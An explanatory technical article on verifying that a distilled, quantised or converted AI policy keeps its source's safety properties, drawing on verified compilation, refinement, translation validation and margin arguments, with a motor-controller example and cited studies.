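# Checking that a distilled or converted AI policy keeps the safety properties of its source, with verified compilation as the model

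## Why a safety check on the original does not carry over to the copy

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to turn what it observes into an action or output. It can be a lookup table that lists an action for each situation. Today it is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps whose coefficients (the weights) come from training rather than from a programmer. The software that steers a robot arm has a policy, and so does a language model, which observes the text so far and outputs the next piece of text.

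Engineers seldom run a policy in exactly the form they trained. They rewrite it for other software or another chip, shrink it to fit the memory they have, or train a smaller model to imitate it. By then they have often tested the original for safety, and occasionally someone has proved something about it, but those results may not hold for the copy. A similar problem arises with compilers, the programs that translate code written by people into code that a machine runs, and for a few compilers computer scientists have solved it with a mathematical proof. Their terms are useful for AI too. The source is the policy or program before translation, and the target is the one that comes out.

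### What engineers do to a trained policy

Conversion rewrites a trained network for another format, library or chip. It keeps the weights and is meant to keep the function the network computes. People convert networks because the framework used for training is too heavy to run on a phone or in a vehicle, or because an analysis tool reads only one format. Verifiers, the programs that try to prove properties of networks, mostly take files in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), a verifier therefore works on f*, the ONNX translation of a network f, rather than on f itself. So a proof about a network may already depend on a conversion.

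Compression makes the network smaller by storing the weights in fewer bits (quantisation) or removing some of them (pruning). The layout mostly survives and the remaining weights keep roughly their old values, but the function changes by an amount that nobody chose. The usual motive is to save memory, though output also comes faster. By Google's figures, its Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters (essentially weights) takes about 69.9 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 17.5 at 4 bits, which is small enough for a good desktop graphics card. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a variant of quantisation in which engineers simulate the coarse storage during training, so that the weights adjust to it and the model loses less quality. Because this training moves the weights, they may no longer be even roughly the same as the original's.

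Distillation goes further by training a new model, or fitting a program such as a decision tree, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The source is called the teacher and the target the student. The target need not keep any of the source's weights and may have a different structure. Only a sample of the source's outputs, on inputs that someone chose, carries over. Chen, Mo and colleagues describe the standard method in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*. The source assigns a probability pᵢ to each possible answer i, the target assigns qᵢ, and training lowers −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ over the sample, plus a second term that penalises departures from the correct answers. For a given source, the first term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

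People usually distil a model to make it faster and cheaper to run. Chen and colleagues add another reason, which is that safety verification takes a long time. Deciding even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so in practice the worst-case running time of every known method grows explosively with the network's size. Someone who wants a proof therefore has good reason to distil first and then verify the copy. Distillation also requires no access to the source's weights, so outsiders can do it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicit distillation lets developers copy a model's capabilities without building equally strong safeguards.

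### Semantics, behaviour and safety

For example, an electric motor's controller might read the shaft speed and the operator's target speed ten times a second, and command a voltage each time. Its one safety rule is that it must never command more than 10 volts.

To prove anything about this controller, we need its semantics, a mathematical definition of what a program or network does on every input. The network's layers specify a function from two speeds to a voltage, but a chip rounds when it computes that function. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for stating and proving facts about networks in the proof-checking language Lean. It writes ⟦G⟧ for the function that a network G computes, with a subscript to show whether the numbers are exact reals or 32-bit rounded numbers. The same weights therefore define two functions, and a controller whose highest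 command is exactly 10 volts in real arithmetic may well command 10.000001 volts on the chip.

Behaviour is the part of an execution that the outside world can observe. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy includes in it the trace of inputs and outputs, and whether the execution stops, runs forever, or goes wrong (say by reading past the end of an array). For the motor controller, the trace is the sequence of speeds it reads and voltages it commands. Behaviour does not include the weights, so two networks with no weight in common can have the same behaviour, which is why replacing one with the other can be legitimate.

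A safety property says that something bad never happens in any run of the system. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. P is a safety property if every execution outside it breaks the rule at some identifiable point and cannot recover. In symbols, whenever σ is not in P, there is a step i such that no continuation β of the first i states of σ gives a sequence in P. A textbook example, from *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019), is that a voltage never exceeds a bound K. If K is below 10.3 volts, a single command of 10.3 volts at step 40 violates this property, whatever the controller does at step 41. "The motor eventually reaches the requested speed" is instead a liveness property, because after any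 finite stretch of failure the motor might still get there.

A safety property covers all runs, including those at speeds nobody has tried, so a thousand clean runs don't prove it, although a single bad run refutes it. Requirements on language models often have the same form ("never gives working instructions for a weapon"), but nobody has an exact definition of the behavior they forbid.

### Where the gap opens

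Suppose engineers prove the 10-volt rule for the source, whose highest command on any input is 9.9 volts, and then quantise it to fit a cheaper chip. The theorem still holds for the function that the old weights define, but the motor now runs on the new ones. George and colleagues describe the general situation, in which one can prove a property of one object while the deployed system executes another. This can happen even without compression. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifying the theoretical network, with its exact arithmetic, is a different problem from verifying the deployed one.

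Tests that engineers run on the source have the same limitation. Ordinary software developers avoid it by testing the target instead. Leroy notes that compiler bugs have little impact on software that developers validate only by testing, because they test the compiled code. But in safety-critical work, formal tools analyse the source code, and one compiler bug can void the guarantees from that analysis.

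AI developers often test compressed models for quality first and for safety later, if at all. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked whether quality scores can stand in for a safety test. Among 45 quantised versions of six language models, nine scored no more than two percentage points below their model's most precise version on quality, but their refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a small Llama model gained about 8 points on a text-similarity score and lost 68 on refusals. The models were small, with around seven billion weights at most, and other language models did the judging, so I would not expect the same rates in bigger systems.

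Nine cases are enough to argue against skipping a safety check on the copy. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of pruning, quantisation and distillation, also warns against using retained performance as a proxy for reliability.

### What compilers offer, and how training differs

Compiler research suggests a more ambitious solution. A verified compiler has been proved, once, to produce code that behaves as the source program prescribes. CompCert, Leroy's compiler for a large subset of C, is a well-known example. If every behaviour of the target is also a behaviour of the source, and every behaviour of the source obeys the 10-volt rule, then the target obeys it too, and nobody has to examine the target. The same holds for any other property that all the source's behaviours satisfy, including properties nobody has thought of yet.

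The obvious difficulty is that training works very differently from compiling. A compiler applies rules based on what the source program means. For example, it turns an addition in C into an addition instruction, and one can prove that the two agree on all numbers. Training adjusts weights until the outputs fit examples. Cordeiro and colleagues note that people traditionally use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm to link them. They also observe that networks cannot learn some properties from data alone, because those properties concern inputs outside the data set. The 10-volt rule is one such property, since a target can match the source at every sampled pair of speeds and still command 14 volts between those samples.

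Distillation is a more hopeful case than learning from the world, though, because the source is itself a general algorithm that engineers can run on any input. It completely defines the function they want, although training uses it at only a limited number of points. So it at least makes sense to ask afterwards whether the copy and the source agree everywhere. For a network trained on labelled photographs, there is no such function to compare against.

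A target trained to imitate its source can still disagree with it on some inputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that with a small network for handwritten digits, and enough examples, source and target chose the same answer on over 99% of test images. Agreement was far lower for a larger image classifier, even though the target had the same architecture as the source and could in principle have copied it perfectly. They attribute much of the shortfall to optimisation, since the target did not fully match the source even on the training images. Agreement still fell short of 100% in all the experiments of *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025).

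### Three questions

Someone approving a target faces three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the source was safe, whether the target is faithful to it, and whether the target is safe.

Showing that a copy is faithful does not show that it is safe. If the source commands 11 volts when the shaft stalls, an exact copy does too, and a verified compiler would reproduce the fault in machine code, along with a proof that the code matches the source. Leroy states what a compiler should guarantee as a conditional, S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec: if the source program S satisfies the specification, so does the compiled code C. Someone still has to establish separately that S satisfies the specification.

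More often, the source is safe and the target matches it approximately. Whether the target is also safe then depends on the kind of approximation. If the source never goes above 9.9 volts and the target stays within 0.05 volts of it on every input, the target cannot exceed 9.95 volts. Chen and colleagues computed such a bound for two toy networks, whose outputs differ by at most 0.107 over a whole square of inputs, and by at most 0.069 after further training. If we know only that the source and target command practically the same voltage on 99% of sampled inputs, we cannot conclude that the target is safe, because all the violations may occur in the remaining 1%. At ten decisions a second, a 1% disagreement rate means one disagreement every ten seconds on average.

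Agreement scores are also easy to misread, because two models that are often right will often agree even if neither is a copy of the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of two independently trained models that are right 75% and 95% of the time, which must agree on at least 70% of cases. Good performance also doesn't show that a target is faithful to its source. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how closely the target agrees with the source and how well it performs its task.

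A target can be safe without being faithful to its source. A controller that always commands zero volts never breaks the rule, but it also never turns the motor. A more practical option is to clip the target's output at 10 volts, which makes the comparison with the source unnecessary. Clipping works because this rule sets one limit on one output. Rules that depend on the situation, as in aircraft collision avoidance, are harder to enforce that way. For ordinary programs, Leroy describes a general way to prove the target safe directly, called proof-carrying code. The producer ships the program with a proof that it meets the specification, and the user checks the proof without having to trust the compiler. For a policy, this requires a new proof about the target, and the difficulty of that proof depends on the target's size and form, regardless of how the engineers obtained it.

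## How a verified compiler guarantees that meaning is preserved

Compiled code seldom resembles its source. An optimising compiler reorders calculations, moves values around and deletes calculations whose results are never used. Proving that it preserves a program's meaning requires a definition of meaning that allows these changes but forbids harmful ones. Leroy sets out five candidates. In them, S is the source program, C is the compiled code, and S ⇓ B means that S can execute with observable behaviour B.

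### Five definitions of preserved meaning

The strictest candidate is that source and target have exactly the same behaviours:

∀B, S ⇓ B ⟺ C ⇓ B

Leroy considers this too strong to be usable. C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. Suppose one expression in the motor controller reads both the shaft speed and the operator's target speed. The source then has two permitted traces, one for each order of reading, but the compiled code has only one because the compiler had to pick an order. Compilers also remove errors. A source program that divides by zero goes wrong even if it never uses the result, but if the compiler deletes the unused division, the compiled code runs normally.

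Refinement allows for both cases:

S safe ⟹ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

If the source is safe, meaning that none of its possible executions goes wrong, then every behaviour of the target is also a possible behaviour of the source. This sense of "safe" is narrow, and a controller that commands 11 volts can be safe in this sense.

Many programs are deterministic, which means that they change their behaviour only in response to different inputs. If the outside world also responds to them in a fixed way, each program has exactly one behaviour, and refinement is equivalent to a third statement:

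∀B ∉ Wrong, S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

Wrong is the set of behaviours that go wrong. The inner arrow now runs from source to target, but the direction makes no difference when each program has only one behaviour. Either way, if the source does not go wrong, the target must do what the source does. Leroy proves this version for CompCert because it is generally much easier to prove. The proof can follow an execution of the source and show that the target can match each step.

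Users mostly care about particular requirements. A specification, Spec, is a condition on behaviours, such as "no command exceeds 10 volts", and C ⊨ Spec means that C never goes wrong and all its behaviours meet the condition. The fourth candidate is the conditional S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec, for one chosen specification. It is weaker than refinement. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) illustrates this with the specification "print a prime number". If the source prints 7 and the compiled code prints 11, the compiler has preserved the specification, even though the source would never print 11. This freedom permits optimisations that are correct only for specific programs, but a change to the specification may require a new proof.

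The last property is preservation of safety alone, S safe ⟹ C safe. It has a long history because, combined with a separate check of the source, it guarantees that the compiled code never violates memory safety. On its own it is very weak. A compiler that turned every program into one that stops immediately would satisfy it, and so would a compiler whose output commanded 14 volts without crashing.

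### Why refinement carries every specification over

As the 10-volt example showed, any condition that all the source's behaviours satisfy also holds for the target's, because refinement makes every target behaviour a behaviour of the source. C ⊨ Spec also requires that the compiled code never go wrong. If it could go wrong, then by refinement the source could too, but a source that meets Spec never goes wrong. Refinement therefore gives S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec for any Spec.

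Refinement is also the weakest condition that preserves every specification. A compiler that preserves every specification must preserve "B is a behaviour of S", which any safe source S meets trivially. The target must then meet it too, so every behaviour of the target is a behaviour of S, which is the definition of refinement. These results cover only conditions on one behaviour at a time, so they don't cover running time or rules that compare several executions, such as secrecy.

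The guarantee depends on the premise that the source is safe, because refinement places no restriction on the compiled code if the source can go wrong on some input. C programmers often meet this problem. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, meaning operations to which the standard assigns no result. It describes a case that the developers of Google's Native Client software discovered. After a routine clean-up of some C code, the program shifted the number 1 left by 32 places on a machine with 32-bit integers, which is undefined, and the compiler turned a security check into an instruction that does nothing. Judged by refinement, the compiler made no mistake, because the check as written had no defined meaning. A proof about the compiler would not have helped the programmers, but a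 proof or an automatic analysis of the source code could have.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Leroy dates the first published correctness proof for a compiler to 1967. It covered a compiler that translated arithmetic expressions into code for a stack machine, and its basic idea can be explained in a page.

The source language has numbers, variables and addition. Its semantics is a function eval(e, s), which gives the value of expression e when s lists the values of the variables:

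- eval(n, s) = n for a number n
- eval(x, s) = s(x) for a variable x
- eval(e₁ + e₂, s) = eval(e₁, s) + eval(e₂, s)

The target machine keeps a stack of numbers and has three instructions. PUSH n puts n on top, LOAD x puts the value of x on top, and ADD removes the top two numbers and puts their sum there. The compiler follows three rules:

- comp(n) = PUSH n
- comp(x) = LOAD x
- comp(e₁ + e₂) = comp(e₁), then comp(e₂), then ADD

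For `x + 3`, the compiler produces `LOAD x`, `PUSH 3`, `ADD`. Starting with `x = 4` and an empty stack, the machine runs as follows.

| Instruction | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|
| LOAD x | 4 |
| PUSH 3 | 4, 3 |
| ADD | 7 |

The semantics also gives eval(x + 3, s) = 4 + 3 = 7, so this test shows that the compiler is right about this expression and this value of x. The theorem covers every expression e, every s and every stack k: if the machine runs comp(e) starting from stack k, it ends with k unchanged and eval(e, s) on top of it.

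The proof is by induction on the structure of expressions. For a number or a variable, the code is one instruction, and the claim follows from what that instruction does. For e₁ + e₂, assume the claim holds for e₁ and e₂, and call their values v₁ and v₂. Running comp(e₁) from k leaves k, v₁. Running comp(e₂) from there leaves k, v₁, v₂. ADD then replaces the top two numbers with v₁ + v₂, which is the value eval assigns to e₁ + e₂. Every expression is built from numbers and variables by finitely many additions, so the claim holds for all expressions.

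The proof fails without the phrase "every stack k". When the machine starts on e₂, the value of e₁ is already on the stack, so a theorem about empty stacks would not apply. Much of the skill in such proofs lies in finding a claim general enough to support its own induction.

A failed proof can also expose a bug. Suppose we add subtraction to the language, with an instruction SUB that subtracts the top number on the stack from the one below it, but the compiler emits the two operands in the wrong order. For x − 3 with x = 4, the machine then computes −1 instead of 1. The induction step for subtraction would require v₂ − v₁ = v₁ − v₂, which can't be proved because it is false whenever v₁ and v₂ differ.

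The addition step also assumes that the plus sign in the semantics and the machine's ADD are the same operation. If the semantics uses ordinary whole numbers and the machine uses 32-bit ones, then for x = 2,147,483,647 the source's value is 2,147,483,650 and the machine's is −2,147,483,646. This mismatch makes the theorem false until someone changes one of the definitions. The semantics of Clight, CompCert's source language, defines the result of signed arithmetic overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined.

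The induction works because the compiler has a rule for translating each kind of expression, so three cases cover infinitely many programs, whereas training has no such rules.

### Simulation, and chains of passes

Real programs have loops, and some, like a motor controller, should never stop, so they have no final result to compare. CompCert's proofs therefore compare the executions of the source and compiled programs step by step, using a technique called simulation.

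A program's state at one moment of its execution consists of its position in the code and the contents of its variables and memory. The prover chooses a relation ~ between source states and target states, then shows that the starting states are related and that final states match. The main task is to show that the steps in between preserve the relation. In the simplest form, called lock-step simulation, the prover shows that if a ~ b and the source can go from a to a′ with inputs and outputs t, then the target can go from b to some b′ with the same t, and a′ ~ b′. By induction, the target reproduces the source's whole trace.

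Choosing the relation is the creative part of the proof. Leroy illustrates this with register allocation. Before this stage, the program can use any number of temporary variables, but the processor has only a few registers, so the compiler assigns each temporary r a location φ(r), which is either a register or a slot in memory. Leroy defines a ~ b to require that r and φ(r) hold the same value only while r is live, meaning that the program may still read its present value. Requiring them to agree at all times would be too strict, because it would prevent temporaries from sharing a location. For example, if the motor controller computes a speed error, uses it to compute a voltage and never reads the error again, one register can serve for both values, even though the voltage overwrites the error. Once the relation is defined this way, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each kind of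 instruction.

Lock-step simulation does not work for a compiler that deletes instructions, because some source steps then have no counterpart in the target. The proof has to let the target take no step in those cases, but not indefinitely. Otherwise, a source that loops forever without output could match a target that is stuck in one state, and the proof would allow a translation that changes the program's behaviour. Leroy therefore attaches a measure to each source state, for example a non-negative whole number, and requires it to decrease whenever the target takes no step. The measure cannot decrease forever, so the target must eventually take a step.

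Compilers work in stages, or passes, and proofs about the passes combine easily. Suppose one verified pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and another turns I into C. If S is safe, then I is also safe, and every behaviour of I is a behaviour of S. Because I is safe, every behaviour of C is a behaviour of I, and therefore of S, so C refines S. Leroy used this to divide CompCert into 14 passes connected by 8 intermediate languages, each with its own formal semantics. That is an unusually high number of languages for a fairly simple compiler, but many differ only slightly, because treating each variation as a separate language made the proofs more convenient.

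### Proving the translator, checking the translation, or shipping a proof

A verified compiler is one route to a trustworthy target. Formally, a compiler is a function Comp that either returns code, OK(C), or reports an error. It counts as verified if someone has proved that, for all S and C,

Comp(S) = OK(C) ⟹ S ≈ C

where ≈ stands for whichever definition of preservation one has chosen. A compiler that reports an error for every program satisfies this definition. It is "verified" and useless. Leroy treats the question of how often a compiler succeeds as one of quality, which developers can settle by testing. The proof guarantees only that the compiler never silently produces wrong code.

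Translation validation checks each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct. A second program, the validator, takes the source program S and the compiled program C and returns true or false. No validator can be right in every case, because whether two programs behave the same is undecidable in general. It must return false whenever it cannot establish that S ≈ C, so it will reject some correct translations. The validator may also contain bugs. It counts as verified if someone has proved that Validate(S, C) = true implies S ≈ C.

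A verified validator can turn any compiler into a verified one. The construction is a short wrapper, Comp′:

1. Run Comp on S. If it reports an error, report an error.
2. If it returns C, run Validate(S, C).
3. If the answer is true, return C. Otherwise report an error.

The proof takes one line. Comp′ returns C only if Validate(S, C) is true, and in that case S ≈ C. Leroy states the theorem for an arbitrary compiler, and the proof assumes nothing about Comp, which could be full of bugs or guess at random.

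CompCert uses this approach in register allocation. The compiler decides which temporaries may share a register by colouring a graph so that no two connected points get the same colour. Good colouring methods are difficult to prove correct but a finished colouring is easy to check, so Leroy left the colouring program unverified and proved a simple checker correct instead. If a colouring fails the check, compilation stops.

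For trained policies this is the most promising of the compiler results, because distillation or quantisation can replace Comp without anyone having to prove anything about the training. The theorem also holds for any relation ≈, including approximate ones such as "the two voltages differ by at most 0.05 on every input". The hard part is then building the validator, which must be sound and must also accept a useful share of the copies engineers give it. A validator that always returns false is sound, but the wrapped pipeline would never deliver a policy.

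Passes no longer combine freely when the relation ≈ is approximate. The argument for chaining them depends on ≈ being transitive, and "within 0.05 volts" is not transitive. After 14 such passes, the target could differ from the source by 0.7 volts, so a controller that began with a maximum of 9.9 volts could break the 10-volt rule.

The third route is the certifying compiler, which returns the code and a certificate, a proof π that C ⊨ Spec. This is the proof-carrying code described earlier, in which the user must trust only the program that checks π. In the original design, the certificate is a complete formal proof. Later researchers found that hints can be enough if a specialised program on the user's side can rebuild the proof from them. For type safety, the certificate can consist of only notes on the types of values, as in the checks that Java systems run on code before executing it.

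Such a certificate covers one specification, so the producer has to supply another proof if the user wants a different one. For properties richer than memory safety, the compiler usually needs a proof about the source to start from. A certificate can also cover preservation itself. In credible compilation, the compiler attaches a full proof of S ≈ C, and the validator only has to check it.

The choice between these routes depends largely on which program is simplest to prove correct. Leroy recommends verifying a validator when it is smaller and simpler than the compiler. For graph colouring, the checker is far simpler than the colouring algorithm. Arithmetic expressions need only a few lines of rules, which can be proved correct directly. Training software is large, and its result depends on data and random starting values, so the natural choice for a learned target is to check it after training.

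### What random testing found

Yang and colleagues independently tested whether such proofs make a practical difference. They built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, and spent three years using it to look for compiler bugs. Each generated program has exactly one correct result under the C standard and ends by printing a checksum of its variables. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably wrong.

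They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including some used for safety-critical embedded systems, both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs. Some failures were very basic. A version of the widely used compiler GCC, shipped with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

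Csmith exposed errors in CompCert's unproved parts that made it silently generate incorrect code. The proved parts did much better. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes a study reporting that the middle-stage bugs found in all the other compilers were absent from CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

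This is good evidence, because the researchers were looking for failures and knew how to find them. They did find errors in the same compiler, but only in the parts without proofs. However, Csmith generated no floating-point arithmetic, which makes up most of what a neural network computes. CompCert's semantics does include 64-bit floating-point numbers, but its users must rely on the proof for these, with no support from this experiment. Comparing compilers also cannot reveal an error that they all share.

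### What a user still has to trust

Leroy lists what a user of CompCert must trust, starting with the definitions of the source and target languages. If the semantics of Clight differs from what C programmers mean, or the semantics of the processor's instructions differs from what the chip does, the compiled program may misbehave even though the theorem is true. Leroy calls this perhaps the most delicate issue and suggests expert review and testing of the definitions, since they are small compared with the compiler.

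When Leroy described the compiler, some stages had no proof, including the parser that reads the C text and the assembler and linker that produce the final file. Verifying an assembler is feasible, but it is less clear what verifying a parser would mean, because it is hard to say what a program's text means except by referring to the structure that the parser produces from it.

The user also relies on the software that turned the verified compiler into an executable program, and on Coq, the proof assistant in which Leroy wrote both the compiler and its proof. Leroy worries least about Coq, because a small kernel rechecks every finished proof. The simplifying assumptions in the semantics may matter more in practice. For example, Leroy's model of the machine assumes infinite memory, so the theorem does not cover programs that run out of memory on a real device.

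Yang and colleagues conclude that verified compilers still need testing, because specifications are complex and error-prone and because proofs seldom cover a system from end to end. Their results on CompCert illustrate this.

### The cost of a proof in 2026

CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. Only 14% of those lines define the compiler's algorithms, while 76% are proof, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. In a small set of benchmarks, the programs it compiled ran on average only 12% slower than GCC's output at its second optimisation level, and more than twice as fast as GCC's output without optimisation.

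For decades, most software projects went without proofs because they took this much work. AI has quickly changed that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs, written in Rocq (formerly Coq), total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At the pace of the CompCert project, that many lines would have taken nearly 13,000 person-years, though the comparison is rough because machine-written proofs are probably wordier. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the average at about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines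 per instruction.

Unlike CompCert's proof, each of these proofs concerns one compiled program and one kind of requirement, roughly that the program exits normally and never crashes or misuses memory. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 starting points that developers already used for random testing, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Because the proofs are about the machine code, users don't have to trust the compiler. But a library can meet this requirement and still compute the wrong answer. CompCert's theorem covers every program compiled with it and every specification of behaviour, so the two line counts measure very different things.

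It matters little that a language model wrote the proofs, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). This is the same arrangement as in proof-carrying code, with the model as the untrusted producer.

A checker cannot establish whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's core library, again at the level of machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that users have to trust. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the checker accepted proofs only against the approved version. An error in those 26,000 lines could make a correct proof worthless. In *The proof is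 in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells such services, but the Signal figures support their argument. Compiler researchers at least have programming languages whose meaning they can write down, and a one-line definition of refinement that suits nearly every program. For a trained policy, someone has to decide what the copy must preserve before a person or machine can start proving that it does.

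## Stating what must be preserved and choosing a method

A proof that a copy matches its source establishes only what the definition of "matches" requires. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) lets the user of a compiler choose any relation between runs of the source and runs of the target. The compiler is correct if every run of the target has a related run of the source. If the chosen relation holds between all pairs of runs, every compiler is correct, including one that ignores its input. Every compiler is also correct under the paper's subtler example, which relates two runs whenever some program produces the first and its compiled version produces the second. So before checking a copied policy, engineers have to choose a relation and work out what follows from it.

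### From exact equality to a single property

The source's output on input x is f(x), the target's is g(x), and X is the region of inputs that matters. For the motor controller, X might contain every pair of speeds between 0 and 3,000 revolutions per minute.

Exact equality requires f(x) = g(x) for every x in X. The copy then meets every requirement on the outputs that the source meets. But a copy that commands 6.0000001 volts where the source commands 6 fails the test, so equality is realistic only for some conversions.

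Refinement requires the target's action to lie in the set of actions that the source allows. A trained network normally computes one output per input, so refinement usually amounts to equality. It becomes useful when engineers describe the source by a set of acceptable actions A(x) and require g(x) to be in A(x). For example, if a route planner rates two roads as equally good, the copy may take either but not a third. A(x) has to be defined sensibly, because a language model that samples its output gives every possible next piece of text a probability above zero. If A(x) means "anything the source could produce", refinement rules out nothing. A threshold such as "anything with a probability of at least 1%" would avoid this.

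ε-equivalence limits the size of the difference: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X. With ε = 0.05 volts, the copy may command 6.04 where the source commands 6, but not 6.2. It may also command 10.02 where the source commands 9.98, although only the copy then breaks the 10-volt rule.

Many policies score a list of options and choose the one that scores highest. For these, top-1 equivalence requires the source and target to choose the same option on every input in X. Suppose a warehouse robot scores "brake" at 0.9 and "steer left" at 0.2. A copy that scores them at 51 and 3 is acceptable, because "brake" still wins. Now suppose the source's scores are 0.500 and 0.490, and the copy's are 0.495 and 0.496. No score has moved by more than 0.006, yet the robot steers instead of braking. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that some pairs of networks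 are ε-equivalent but not top-1 equivalent for this reason.

They also note that pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, which typically makes it impossible to prove top-1 equivalence over a large region. Earlier researchers had proved it only for small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs. Teuber and colleagues propose requiring the same choice only where the source is confident. Classifiers commonly turn raw scores zᵢ into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σ e^zⱼ, and the requirement applies wherever the source gives some option a probability of at least δ. With δ = 0.9, the copy must brake if the source gives braking a probability of 97%, but may do anything if the source gives it 60%.

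This relation depends on the source's confidence being meaningful. It also leaves the copy unconstrained when that confidence is low, for example when a shape may or may not be a pedestrian. This is a serious gap in a safety check, and engineers would need another rule for those inputs, such as braking.

The most permissive choice is to preserve one named property, so if the source obeys the 10-volt rule, the target must too. A copy that turns the motor backwards at 9 volts would still pass.

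### The margin rule

ε-equivalence becomes a safety guarantee when the source keeps some distance from the limit. Suppose that for every x in X the source satisfies f(x) ≤ c − m, where c is the limit and m is the margin, and that |f(x) − g(x)| < m. Then g(x) < c for every x in X. The proof is one line:

g(x) = f(x) + (g(x) − f(x)) < (c − m) + m = c

The argument applies to each input separately, so the limit and the margin may both vary with x. It also works for lower limits. But both conditions must hold everywhere in the region, not just at sampled inputs.

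Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues give a small example of a limit that varies with the situation in *Vehicle*. A simulated car drives along a straight road 6 units wide, in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 unit per time step, with a position sensor that is wrong by at most 0.25. A neural network reads the current sensor value s and the previous one s′, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, v. The researchers proved that the car never leaves the road if v + 2s − s′ lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever s and s′ are both within 3.25 of the centre.

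Suppose for some network this expression always stays between −1.20 and 1.20. Replacing the network with a copy changes only v. If the copy's v always differs from the original's by less than 0.05, the copy satisfies the rule, and the proof about the car applies to it without further work on wind or sensors.

The margin rule is a special case of a general recipe from Abate and colleagues. To guarantee that the target meets a requirement, one must prove at least that every target output related to the source's output meets it. If "related" means "within 0.05 volts" and the requirement is "at most 10 volts", the source must stay at or below 9.95 volts. The recipe also works in the other direction. If engineers know only that the source stays at or below 10 volts, they can conclude that the target stays at or below 10.05 volts.

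When a policy chooses between options, the margin G is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If every score changes by less than G/2, the top option stays the same, because its score falls by less than G/2 and no other score rises by as much as G/2. High confidence guarantees a minimum margin. If one option has a probability of at least δ, the others share at most 1 − δ, so it is at least δ/(1 − δ) times as probable as any other. Teuber and colleagues show that this makes the gap in raw scores at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. A copy whose raw scores are all within 1.09 of the source's will therefore make the same choice wherever the source is at least 90% confident.

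At δ = 0.5 the guaranteed gap is ln 1 = 0, so the margin rule proves nothing. The same is true at any decision boundary, where two options tie for first place. A network's scores normally vary continuously with its inputs, so if the robot brakes at one input and steers left at another, two options must tie somewhere on the line between them. The margin rule therefore cannot prove that source and copy agree along the whole line, however small the difference between them. Teuber and colleagues found experimentally that bounds on the difference did not help them prove top-1 equivalence. They argue that this limitation is fundamental, which is why they turned to confidence.

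Numerical limits can have zero margin too. A controller trained to start the motor as fast as possible may well command exactly the 10-volt limit, and then no ε above zero is small enough to guarantee the copy's safety. The copy may still be safe, but engineers have to ensure this another way, for instance by clipping its output or proving directly that it stays within the limit.

### Requirements that compare several runs

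A single run can show that the 10-volt rule has been broken, but some requirements can be judged only by comparing runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, called such a requirement a hyperproperty, meaning a condition on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. A refinement can violate a hyperproperty that the original system satisfied. For example, suppose a system can freely choose to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An observer learns nothing about the secret from the list of possible outputs, which is 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A second system that always outputs the secret bit is a refinement of the first, because each of its runs was possible in the original, but it reveals the secret.

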